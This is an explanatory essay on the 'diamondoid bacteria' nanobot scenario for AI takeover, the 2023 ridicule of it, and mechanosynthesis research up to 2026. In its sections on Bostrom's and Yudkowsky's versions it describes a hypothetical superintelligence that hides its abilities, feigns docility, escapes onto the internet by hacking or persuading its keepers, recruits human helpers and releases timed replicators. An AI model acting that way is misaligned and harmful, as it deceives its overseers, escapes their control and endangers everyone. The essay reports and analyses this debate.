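# Mockery of nanobot doom scenarios and how AI risk advocates changed their examples

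## What was the nanobot scenario, and what was it meant to show?

In the nanobot scenario, an artificial intelligence far more capable than people kills every human being. It designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spreads them around the world unnoticed, and then sets them off all at once. For years this was the best-known answer to the question of what a computer program could physically do to people if it turned against them. In 2023 the scenario reached newspapers and popular podcasts, where critics mocked it. By then several other writers who feared an AI takeover had published accounts that did not rely on nanobots.

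The AI in the story is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, though it need not hate anyone. It is also a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested comparing the gap to that between an ordinary person and a beetle, rather than that between a genius and an ordinary person. A *nanobot* is a hypothetical microscopic machine that most writers imagine can copy itself. The *mechanism* of a scenario is the physical means by which the AI kills or disables people, such as nanobots or hijacked weapons.

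Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the person most closely associated with the nanobot scenario. Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith also take the risk of AI takeover seriously, but their accounts of it differ from his. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Christiano worked on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. Carlsmith is a philosopher who wrote a long report for Open Philanthropy on whether advanced AI would seek power.

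### The machines

The nanobots in Yudkowsky's scenario come from *molecular nanotechnology*, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects molecule by molecule with tiny machines. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), an investigation by a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes the idea as a shrunken version of ordinary mass manufacturing, with belts, gears and manipulator arms. Much of the appeal was that a "nanofactory" able to build almost anything could build another nanofactory, so their number could keep doubling. Forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion, provided that raw material and energy hold out.

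Parts that small would have to be very stiff to keep their shape, and the favourite candidate material was *diamondoid*. The word is confusing because it has two meanings. Chemists use it for a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the simplest of which is adamantane. Nanotechnology advocates use it more broadly for any very stiff covalent solid, including carbon nanotubes and even sapphire. titotal, who has done some research on aluminium oxide, which sapphire is made of, had never heard anyone call it diamondoid. *Diamondoid mechanosynthesis* is the proposed construction method, in which a tool mechanically places atoms or small molecules to build a diamond-like structure.

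By the early 2000s, it was already easy to joke about "grey goo", the idea that runaway nanobots might eat everything on Earth and leave a uniform sludge. Prince Charles's reported worry about it made it easier to mock. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* mentioned the prince and the calls for a research ban, but dismissed grey goo as "a purely imaginary danger".

### Bostrom's version

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the nanobots part of a longer story about how an AI might come to power. The AI at first depends on its human programmers. Once it becomes better than they are at designing AI, it improves itself until it far surpasses them. It then prepares in secret, hiding its abilities and acting docile. It gets onto the internet by hacking its way out or persuading its keepers, makes or steals money, and finds people to do physical work for it. It attacks only when it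 no longer needs secrecy.

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI uses replicators in its strike. It needs almost no stockpile, since a weapon that copies itself can start from one working copy. The AI could let a few replicators drift around the world at a concentration too low for anyone to detect. At a set time they would multiply everywhere at once and produce poison gas, or mosquito-like robots that hunt for people. Bostrom also described a variant in which an AI that was sure nobody could interfere with it might not attack at all. It would cover the planet with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, perhaps within weeks, and humanity would die from loss of habitat.

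In the same chapter, Bostrom also listed ways for a superintelligence to take power without inventing any weapon: hijacking political processes, quietly manipulating financial markets, biasing the flow of information, and hacking existing weapons. These are early and very brief examples of an *existing-means scenario*, a takeover story that relies on known kinds of weapons, robots, computers, money and human helpers. But he thought such routes might be needlessly slow compared with machinery working at molecular speed.

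Bostrom also warned readers not to fixate on the details, which he thought nobody could know. He argued that one could set the means aside and still conclude that a superintelligence with no rivals and no effective safeguards would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its own goals. This is an *unstated-mechanism argument*, in which someone concludes that AI could defeat humanity without specifying how. Bostrom had therefore published the main alternatives to the nanobot story nine years before the wave of mockery, in the same chapter as the mosquito robots.

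*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected to the scenario's underlying assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, yet no animal gained command of the planet. His objection does not depend on nanotechnology and would apply equally to a takeover by hacked drones.

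### Yudkowsky's version

The version critics seized on is shorter and much more vivid. It appears in the second item of *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to be lethal. Yudkowsky posted the list on the web forum LessWrong in June of that year.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets access to the internet and uses commercial suppliers and an unwitting human helper to obtain crude molecular machinery. It uses that to build better machinery, and eventually "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using elements in the air. The bacteria spread around the world on high-altitude winds, settle in people's bloodstreams and wait for a timer to go off, at which point everyone dies within the same second. Yudkowsky tells this story in one long paragraph, mostly in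 the present tense, whereas Bostrom had spread his over a chapter and hedged it at each turn.

Yudkowsky coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". When titotal searched for it in 2023, Google Scholar returned nothing, and an ordinary web search found only a handful of pages, all leading back to Yudkowsky. The earliest was a Twitter post of 15 September 2021. Someone may have said the phrase aloud earlier, but no scientific literature uses it, and the machines would not be bacteria in any biological sense. titotal took the phrase for poetic licence but thought it a serious mistake, because it sounds like a technical term, so a curious reader looks it up, finds nothing and concludes that the whole thing is made up.

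The idea is much older than the phrase. In a chapter for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked how an AI might get from an internet connection to large-scale control of the physical world, and his leading example was molecular nanotechnology. He acknowledged that he did not know the route. He wrote that an AI that found one path blocked would try another, much as a hacker chains together several small weaknesses to take over a computer. Bostrom reprinted a version of the nanotechnology route in 2014 and credited Yudkowsky. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, had considered airborne, sun-powered replicators like those in the scenario in a 2000 paper and judged them very difficult but possible in theory.

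Some readers on Yudkowsky's side of the argument disliked the nanobot scenario. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post, called molecular nanotechnology "a fairly common trope" on the site and complained that the breezy treatment of the physics sounded very much like a crackpot's.

### The lower-bound argument

Yudkowsky offered the diamondoid bacteria as an example of the least a superintelligence could do, not as a forecast. *AGI Ruin* introduces them as a "lower-bound model", and explains that nanotechnology is the usual example because detailed analysis already exists of what it could achieve at a minimum. Those minimums, Yudkowsky wrote, "are sufficient to carry the point". Bostrom had said much the same in 2014, arguing that any concrete scenario people devise can at best show the minimum a superintelligence could achieve, because the superintelligence might find a shorter path.

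The reasoning behind the floor starts from biology. Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight and copy themselves, so machines of that kind clearly can exist. But evolution builds by small mutations, each of which has to be useful on its own, so it rarely finds a design whose parts are useless until they are all in place. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the freely rotating wheel, which needs both a wheel and a bearing to work. He knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced one, whereas a human engineer can design both parts at once. He inferred that physics must permit tiny machines much stronger and more energy-dense than any living cell, which evolution has never reached but a designer could. Since a superintelligence is by definition a far better designer than any human, he concluded that it could build at least these machines, and that ordinary cells would have little defence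 against them.

The early steps look broadly sound, though chemists have disputed how Yudkowsky put them. The argument depends mostly on the last step, because "this AI could find such a design, build it and release it before anyone stopped it" is a much bigger claim than "some such design exists". In support, *AGI Ruin* cites a past failure of scepticism. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shapes into which proteins fold, and fell quiet after AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program, largely managed it. This counts against one objection, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could build a self-copying machine unlike anything in nature, since predicting the shape of an existing protein does not involve making anything.

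The essay also uses nanobots to illustrate the general claim that a sufficiently capable AI could become independent of human infrastructure. Once an AI had its own self-copying factories, it would no longer have to keep people alive to run the power stations. Yudkowsky used nanotechnology, too, to indicate roughly how powerful a useful AI would have to be. He argued that a friendly AI would have to do something drastic to stop other developers from building a dangerous one, and his stock example was using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run. He said this was not his actual plan, but he thought a useful AI would need about that much power. An AI that powerful could also kill everyone if its makers had got its goals wrong.

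To persuade, a lower bound should be easier to believe than the claim it supports. Nanobots met that standard only for readers who knew Drexler's work well and saw them as a cautious example backed by calculations. Everyone else found them the least believable part of the essay, and a reader who doubted them had little reason to go on to the claim they were meant to support.

### Three claims that people run together

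Critics and defenders of the scenario often talk past each other because they are arguing about different claims: that such machines are physically possible, that an AI could build them within a few years of becoming capable enough to try, and that the case for AI risk depends on them. The second claim implies the first, since an AI could not build machines that physics rules out, but otherwise none of the claims implies another.

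In a comment under titotal's article, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguished whether a nanofactory is possible from how quickly one could be built. Both gave probabilities, which they admitted were guesses. Kokotajlo put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80%, and titotal put it at 10% at most. They nearly agreed once any material was allowed. Kokotajlo gave 95% to something dramatically more impressive than ordinary life, and titotal gave more than 95% to something more impressive than bacteria and viruses, without claiming to know how much more. They disagreed mainly about how long it would take to build one. Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that a million superintelligences could produce some very powerful nanofactory within a few years, though only about 5% that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal expected them to fail,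 because experiments would run at the pace of human laboratories and an automated laboratory would itself take years to build.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the same two questions separately. The online *Resources for Chapter 6* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, list one objection that the AI's technology is impossible science fiction and another that a superintelligence would need a long time to gain a decisive advantage.

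Laboratory results can't settle whether the case for AI risk depends on nanobots, because that is a question about the structure of the argument. Kokotajlo remarked in passing that if a superintelligence needed ten years or more to develop nanotechnology, it would probably have better ways of taking over by then. *AGI Ruin* itself names dangers that need no nanotechnology, including an AI that builds a smarter successor on hacked computers and an AI that can manipulate people like machinery. Those dangers would remain even if a chemist proved diamondoid bacteria impossible, and a working nanobot would not show that any AI was going to be misaligned. The mechanism does affect how a catastrophe would unfold. An AI that fought with hacked weapons and hired helpers might still win, but it would struggle to kill eight billion people in the same second.

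## Who mocked the nanobots in 2023, and what were they mocking?

Yudkowsky described the diamondoid bacteria scenario to a mass audience on a podcast in February 2023, and the two hosts did not mock it. The harshest attack on it by a named writer came in June, in an article by Émile Torres. Between the two, an op-ed in *TIME* had made Yudkowsky famous for proposing that governments should be ready to bomb data centres. Much of that year's ridicule was about the bombing proposal or his certainty that everyone would die, and had little to do with nanobots.

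### A podcast about cryptocurrency

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, who host the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, had planned an episode about ChatGPT and what might come after it, but they were unprepared for the conversation they had. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams told people not to listen unless they were prepared for an existential crisis, and admitted that he didn't know enough to disagree with the guest. *Full Transcript*, a lightly edited text on LessWrong, records the exchange.

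Early on, Adams asked how people would experience a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that mostly they wouldn't, because they would be dead, and Adams laughed. Yudkowsky then summarized the nanobot story from *AGI Ruin*, adding a ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. In this version, the AI's hapless human helper mixes up a new kind of ribosome that works in diamondoid instead of protein, and this ribosome builds the bacteria.

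He introduced the story as "the actual catastrophe scenario for AI", then added a couple of sentences at the end saying it was a lower bound, since an AI smarter than himself might think of something better. A cryptocurrency investor hearing the story for the first time could reasonably take it for a forecast.

Neither host questioned the bacteria. Adams had many questions but let Hoffman go first, and Hoffman asked about the alignment problem and how close the point of no return might be. When Hoffman spoke of AIs enslaving people, Yudkowsky objected that they wouldn't, and Adams corrected the word to "murder".

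Nanotechnology came up again later in the conversation, when Adams asked why it was so hard to give an AI basic morals. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could yet give one even a much more modest task, such as copying a strawberry cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. He thought the copying would take very primitive nanotechnology or very advanced biotechnology, so any AI able to do it could also invent new and dangerous things.

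Yudkowsky also complained that eminent scientists were making fun of the danger from AI without engaging with the arguments for it, and pointed listeners to his written reply to one of them, the AI researcher François Chollet. So in February, before the op-ed and Torres, he was already describing ridicule of AI catastrophe in general.

Questions about machinery came shortly afterwards, in a follow-up session with listeners, transcribed in *Transcript*. One listener objected that an AI has no body, and that even in the doomsday story it needed people to make "the global, perfect killing virus". (The story involved a bacterium, but the objection still applies.) Yudkowsky asked the audience to picture a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. He said they would use human hands at first because that was quickest,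 but would want their own machinery as soon as possible because humans would seem extremely slow to them. For how they might build it, he referred people to Drexler's book *Nanosystems*.

Hoffman was not satisfied, because the argument seemed to rely on technology that doesn't exist. Hoffman also couldn't see how the internet would manifest itself in real life with the robots of 2023. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was whether the AI was smart enough to invent its own technology, as humans had done instead of making do with the grass and trees of the savanna. This is a fair answer to the claim that today's robots are too clumsy, but it leaves open how long the inventing and building would take. Kokotajlo and titotal later found that this was their real disagreement.

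Yudkowsky seems to have considered nanotechnology one of the more solid parts of his case. He told the same audience that he would much rather have an AI work on nanotechnology than on alignment, partly because people could check its answers. He said it is easier to check a claim about the tensile strength of sapphire than to tell whether someone is telling the truth about alignment. He may well have been right, but hardly anyone listening could check such a claim themselves, so they had to judge the nanobot story by how it sounded.

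Adams also passed on a ruder complaint, that this was "just the latest Doomerist AI death cult". People had already predicted the end of the world from nuclear weapons and pandemics, and now they were predicting it from AI. Yudkowsky replied using Laplace's rule for estimating a chance from a short track record, which adds one to the number of times the thing has happened and divides by the number of trials plus two. With one earlier doomsday technology and no doomsday, that gives (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or one in three. Critics could make the figure as low as they liked by counting every neighbour who had ever predicted disaster. Yudkowsky argued that nobody learns how a bomb or an AI works by psychoanalysing the people who worry about it.

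Readers on LessWrong were harsher than the hosts. One, a self-described big fan of Yudkowsky's work, accused him of turning possibilities into certainties by reasoning that because nanomachines are possible, an AI will build factories in record time and control the planet with them. The reader called this "magical thinking". Others objected that Yudkowsky had argued for these steps at length, and the critic conceded that these were arguments but still considered them wrong.

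The thread then moved on to ordinary biology, but leaving out the diamondoid did not make it easier to persuade readers that *everyone* would die. A defender claimed that an unscrupulous medium-sized laboratory could develop a virus to wipe out humanity within ten years, and within twenty, a microbe that would also kill every plant and animal. A reader who works on the evolution of prokaryotes, the group that includes bacteria, offered a video call to hear how that would work.

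### The op-ed in TIME

*TIME* published Yudkowsky's op-ed on 29 March. Skeptic magazine quoted its central claim, that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The op-ed described the physical means in a single sentence. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI on the internet could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and from there build artificial life or go straight to "postbiological molecular manufacturing". Readers of Drexler would have recognised this as nanotechnology, but few others would.

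Yudkowsky's remedy, an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, was much easier to understand. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if enforcing the halt required it. Readers noticed the discussion of air strikes and nuclear risk in a weekly news magazine, although he was not asking anyone to start a nuclear war.

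Within days, Peter Doocy of Fox News read out the op-ed's line about everyone on Earth dying at a White House press briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about it. People in the room laughed, perhaps at the prediction or at Doocy's deadpan delivery, but not at nanobots, which his question did not mention.

In June, Torres attacked both the *TIME* op-ed and the nanobots, but took the nanobots from other sources. Torres's article mentioned the op-ed by name twice, both times for its willingness to risk thermonuclear war. The op-ed contained very little about nanobots, and Torres's article suggests that they were also a very small part of the reaction to the op-ed.

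Two long interviews followed. On Lex Fridman's podcast, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a fast-thinking mind shut in a box, connected to the internet of a civilisation of very slow aliens, and to think about how to get out. Listeners can come up with their own means of escape, so they have no exotic machine to object to.

Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky the day after the op-ed appeared. The four-hour episode, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), came out on 6 April. Patel described it as an attempt to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone. Yudkowsky said early on that he had assumed a halt to AI had no popular support, but decided to call for one publicly after friends told him that people outside the technology industry were much more open to it. This surprised Patel, who had expected the "weirdos" of Silicon Valley to be the ones who could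 accept an idea like AI-built nanomachines.

Near the end, Patel compared Yudkowsky's argument to one about nanobots. He imagined somebody who had read Drexler and explained from first principles that some tiny machines will copy themselves, that these will outcompete the rest, and that the whole world will therefore turn into goo with 99% probability. Patel couldn't refute this step by step but didn't believe it either, and he felt much the same about Yudkowsky's argument. He had already made a similar comparison to a theologian who predicts the Rapture. The nanobot comparison was friendly, but it relied on the old joke about grey goo, which gave Patel a ready-made example of a clever argument with a ridiculous conclusion.

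This didn't work on Yudkowsky because he didn't find the conclusion ridiculous. He said something like it had already happened once, when life spread over the Earth. He also expected nanosystems to take the world apart in the fairly near future, though with an intelligence directing them. He asked whether Patel accepted that intelligent things would eventually design other intelligent things, and that this would change everything people call normal. Patel did, so Yudkowsky said the same scepticism would rule out something Patel himself believed. Patel called that a good point but added that it left open how and when the change would happen. He finished the interview unpersuaded that doom was likely.

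### Torres's attack

*Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, which Truthdig published on 30 June 2023, is the fullest attack on the nanobot scenarios from that year by a writer outside the circle that took them seriously. Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, wrote it as part of a series criticizing what Torres calls the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres thinks these movements produced both the race to build AGI and the people who panic about it.

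The article separates two meanings of "existential risk". Bostrom and others use the term for anything that would stop humanity from reaching its long-term potential, which on Torres's reading means colonising the universe and filling it with trillions of digital people. Torres finds that vision repellent and sees no reason to protect it. In ordinary speech, an existential risk is one that would kill everybody. Torres agrees that people should care about that if it were plausible, so the article has to address how an AI could do it.

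Torres quoted three scenarios in reply. One was the passage from *Superintelligence* with the nerve gas and the mosquito-like robots. The other two came from Yudkowsky's spoken answer to a question about how an AI could leave no survivors. In one, the AI releases a cold so mild that nobody tries hard to stop it. Once 80% of people have caught it, it turns out to have slightly changed their brains, so that a certain musical tone makes them highly suggestible. Yudkowsky saw that this would not necessarily kill everyone and moved on to the diamondoid bacteria. He mentioned a calculation, almost certainly the one in Robert Freitas's 2000 paper, of how quickly "aerovores", machines that feed on the air, could multiply until they blotted out the sun.

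The article does not name the interview. Its wording differs from the story Yudkowsky told on Bankless in February, which doesn't mention a cold, a tone or aerovores, so he evidently told the story more than once that year and varied it.

Torres followed the quotations with mockery, asking whether any of this makes sense "or does it sound like utter madness?" Most of what follows is argument. Torres cited Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and found no such evidence. Torres then considered two replies that believers might make. One was that a superintelligence would have powers no human can foresee, which Torres dismissed as an appeal to magic.

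The other reply was about expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. If everyone's death is bad enough, even a minute chance of mosquito robots might deserve attention. Torres answered that the same reasoning would justify almost anything. If a stranger warned you that your next sneeze would blow up the universe, you would have to avoid ever sneezing again, because the loss would be enormous even though the chance is tiny. Philosophers call a version of this puzzle Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger gets five dollars out of you by threatening to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe.

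Pascal's mugging is a good objection to anyone who argues from tiny probabilities, but Yudkowsky wasn't doing so. In the op-ed he specifically denied that he meant a remote chance, and called everyone's death the obvious thing to expect. The earlier objection, that an extraordinary claim needs a believable account of how it would come true, does apply to him.

Torres had believed much more of this a few years earlier. In *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, Torres (2019) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if nobody solved the control problem before the first AGI, "the default outcome could be total human annihilation". Futurism reported another warning, in which Torres imagined telling a superintelligence to bring about world peace. The superintelligence hacks into government systems and launches every nuclear weapon, because there can be no war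 without people. Torres wrote that its makers could forbid this, but asked what its plan B would be.

By June 2023 Torres had "recently changed my tune", and gave as a major reason that nobody could say how an AGI would kill everyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because at least one of the scenarios that now sounded mad, Bostrom's robots, had been in print since 2014, five years before Torres warned of annihilation in the *Bulletin*. Torres's opinion of the people making the argument had changed too. Torres ends the 2023 article by calling the TESCREAL movements the real and immediate threat, and complains that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI companies were already doing, such as paying Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through descriptions of violence and abuse.

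Torres's story of an AI that launches nuclear weapons relied on existing means, but it does not meet the standard Torres set in the 2023 article. Torres was asking for a way to kill literally everyone, including people in the Amazon and Antarctica, and the same article cites a study in which three billion people survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Self-copying machines that reach every bloodstream on Earth would meet the standard, if anyone could build them. Insisting on total extinction therefore left Torres with fewer alternatives to nanobots.

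### The rest of the year

Some of the most prominent people who dismissed AI doom in 2023 scorned the idea that an AI would *want* to take over, rather than the idea that it would use nanobots. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that summer that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought that people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. Both objections apply equally whether the AI in the story uses nanobots or rifles.

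In August George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone, debated Yudkowsky on video, with Patel as host. Much of Hotz's argument was about timing. He said that if machines gained their abilities gradually, over decades, people would have time to respond, and no single system would leap ahead of everybody else. This is a challenge to the nanobot story, which needs an AI that can get far ahead in secret, but Hotz was questioning how fast AI would advance more than whether nanobots could work.

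The most detailed treatment of the machines themselves was titotal's investigation, which tested the scenario against the chemistry. It also prompted mockery on a forum whose members make fun of the rationalists, the loose community that grew up around LessWrong. One commenter there looked at Yudkowsky's replies to titotal and gave up because they found the tone cultish. The same person later returned and wrote that the idea of stiffer bacteria got more stupid the longer one thought about it. This comment mocked the nanobots directly, but it came from a small forum whose members had made up their minds about Yudkowsky long before.

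### What people were laughing at

The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" was easy to mock because it sounds comic to someone who has never heard of diamondoid. Torres needed to do little more than quote it beside Bostrom's "target-seeking mosquito-like robots". An advocate could have avoided this fairly easily by choosing plainer language. But that would not have satisfied Hoffman, the LessWrong critic or the commenter who discussed stiffer bacteria, because they doubted that anyone could build such machines, or build them so fast.

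Ridicule of Yudkowsky's certainty was at least as common. Examples include the "death cult" jibe, Patel's comparison with the Rapture, and *Skeptic*, which followed the quotation about everyone dying by asking, "How obvious is our coming collapse?" Patel also challenged this certainty directly. Yudkowsky had conceded that training AI on human writing might make a good outcome ten times more likely, but then described this as going from 0% to 0%. Patel could see why people should be wary, but not how anyone concluded that there was no hope at all. Replacing nanobots with hacked drones would not answer this complaint, which applies to any forecast that everyone will certainly die.

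The reaction to the proposed use of force was closer to horror than amusement. Torres quoted Yudkowsky's reply to a Twitter user who had asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky said that enough people should survive, living close enough together, to keep the species going and feed themselves. Torres called the reply "jaw-dropping" and connected it to the nuclear passage in the op-ed. Nanobots are only indirectly relevant here. Yudkowsky could contemplate such losses because he expected an AI to kill everyone, and he usually used nanobots to explain how it would.

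A good deal of the mockery was about Yudkowsky himself, and some of it was affectionate. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, wrote in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that the "arrogant doomerism" of Yudkowsky's Bankless appearance was charming. Hanania enjoyed how annoyed Yudkowsky seemed at having to explain things again to people who were about to be wiped off the Earth. A listener who was mostly convinced by Yudkowsky's arguments was less forgiving, and thought his interview on the economics podcast EconTalk was a disaster. The host, Russ Roberts, opened with a gentle question, asking why Yudkowsky thought AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky told Roberts to explain why it wouldn't, so that he could pick holes in the explanation.

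## Were the critics right about the science?

The critics were largely right about where the science stood in 2023. Nobody had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond in the way the nanobot designs require, and the one laboratory that tried gave up on diamond after ten months. In 2026 a company in Ottawa came close to that step on silicon, so the critics' timetable now looks too slow. Nobody knows yet how fast a superintelligence could complete the remaining steps.

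### Placing two atoms on diamond

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Mechanosynthesis instead uses a tool to put each piece in place. titotal compares this to bricklaying, except that a tool this small cannot grip anything and has to bond chemically to the piece it carries. It is as if the bricklayer had to glue a hand to the brick, glue the brick to the wall, and then rip the hand away and hope the brick stayed on the wall.

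Starting in the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the main attempt to turn this into a technology, the Nanofactory Collaboration. They wanted a machine, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn natural gas or acetylene into diamondoid products. It would have needed electricity and cooling, so it was much less ambitious than airborne bacteria that live on sunlight. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and then assemble a nanofactory. They expected to finish everything but the nanofactory by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every paper on the project's publication list was theoretical or computational.

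titotal went through one of these papers in detail. Its authors simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage with germanium or silicon atoms at two of its corners, where the carbon pair was attached, because the authors hoped the pair would come off those atoms more easily.

In the simulation, lowering the tool was easy because the carbon pair released about 3 electronvolts (eV) of energy as it bonded to the diamond. Withdrawing the tool took about 5 eV, roughly the energy needed to break one strong chemical bond. A machine could supply that energy by pulling, but lifting the pair back up with the tool would take less energy than leaving it on the diamond. When the researchers simulated the moving atoms, the germanium tool left the pair behind in only one run out of five, and the silicon tool never did. They considered one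 success in five enough for a proof of concept, but not for manufacturing.

A later paper called this analysis too simple and reported that, in a more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but didn't know enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force to call the result wrong. Simulations had given success rates of both 20% and 100% for the same tool, so it needed to be tested experimentally.

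The tools also interfered with one another. If two of them met with their carbon pairs facing, they would tend to fuse, and a tool that touched its neighbour's side could pull off hydrogen atoms, which would spoil the carbon pair it carried. A nanofactory would need many tools working close together, so its designers would have to find a way to keep them apart.

### The attempt at Nottingham

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined the project after arguing against it. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of molecular nanotechnology, he wrote that even the simple reaction for placing a pair of carbon atoms was nearly impossible in practice. But he approved of trying, and his group started work in 2008 as the collaboration's only experimental team.

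After ten months on diamond, the researchers had a few blurry microscope images. Moriarty explained to titotal that their microscope scans a surface with a very sharp tip, and the picture depends on the last few atoms of that tip. On silicon, experimenters can repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, which coats it with silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so they had to move the tip to a piece of metal to repair it, then move it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas silicon mostly needs heating to about 1,200 °C and cooling again. Without a clear picture of the surface, nobody could tell whether an atom had landed on it.

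The group switched to silicon after about a year and did much better. They used a tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch on the surface. This was real mechanical chemistry, but they didn't place any atoms.

titotal concluded in 2023 that research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead", while insisting that it had been honest science and that most good ideas fail. People joke that fusion power is always 20 years away, and titotal thought molecular nanotechnology was about 20 years away from being 20 years away. At the current rate of research, titotal guessed, it would take at least 60 years, if it happened at all.

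Moriarty thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off, and told titotal that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon." He pointed out that IBM researchers had used a microscope to spell out the company's name in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, yet nobody had built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure that way. Researchers mostly pushed atoms around on a surface, and routinely picking one up and putting it down again was much harder.

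Supporters of the technology had also been far too optimistic before. In a 1999 estimate found by titotal, Yudkowsky reported that Drexler's ballpark figure for its arrival was 2015 and guessed that it would come by 2010 at the latest. This is a good reason to distrust their dates, though it has no bearing on whether the machines are possible.

### Carbon on silicon in 2026

The research was more active than it looked, because some of it had moved into a private company. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote two 2026 papers from CBN Nano Technologies, which has funding from the Canadian government and a banknote-printing company. The May paper, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon.

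The experimenters in effect reversed the usual microscope arrangement, in which a sharp tip scans a flat surface. They stood tall molecules on a flat surface, each acting as a tip, and moved a blunt silicon chip above them. Each molecule could first produce an image of the chip and then transfer its carbon pair. Ordinary chemistry can make these molecules identical, so nobody had to keep repairing a tip. An iodine atom capped the carbon until the experimenters removed it with a voltage. The cap partly solves the problem of tools reacting with each other, but only while it is in place.

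The experimenters removed two atoms from the chip's hydrogen coating where they wanted the carbon to go, brought the chip and the molecule together, and pulled them apart. The pair of carbon atoms ended up in the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They repeated the process to draw an X from 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, making a chain of four atoms. When they made two such chains side by side, adding the second pair worked in 45 of 49 attempts for one chain and 27 of 32 for the other.

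As in the old simulation, the carbon pair was attached to germanium, and the experimenters needed it to detach from the germanium and stay bonded to the silicon. Calculations put the germanium bond at 5.200 eV and the silicon bond at 5.139 eV, so if anything the carbon should have come back with the tool. It usually stayed on the silicon, so the bond calculations were a poor guide to whether the transfer would work. The tool can release what it carries, at least on this surface, unlike the bricklayer in titotal's analogy, who can't get a hand free.

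The coating mattered a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled a silicon atom off the surface instead. When they redesigned the molecule, mainly by replacing its germanium atom with carbon, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. That makes it useful for carving silicon, and they used it to remove about ten atoms, one after another, to make an L shape.

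These results make Moriarty's remark about picking up and dropping atoms out of date, along with titotal's description of a field that had "barely gotten to step 1". The 60-year estimate assumed the research pace of 2023, so it now looks too pessimistic, at least about the early steps. But the work is still at an early stage. The experimenters placed the carbon on silicon, not diamond, in a high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero. They used a fresh molecule for each placement and moved it closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking a new image after each step.

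If each placement succeeds 93% of the time, the chance of ten successes in a row is about 48%, and of a hundred about one in 1,400. A self-copying machine would need far more than a hundred placements, so it would have to find and fix its own mistakes. Blue and colleagues have taken a first step towards this by removing a stray silicon atom. They also disclose that the company hopes to commercialise the technology and keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property.

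### Is biology held together by static cling?

In November 2023, Yudkowsky commented under titotal's article that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria. This started another argument, because ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, which are strong bonds formed when atoms share electrons.

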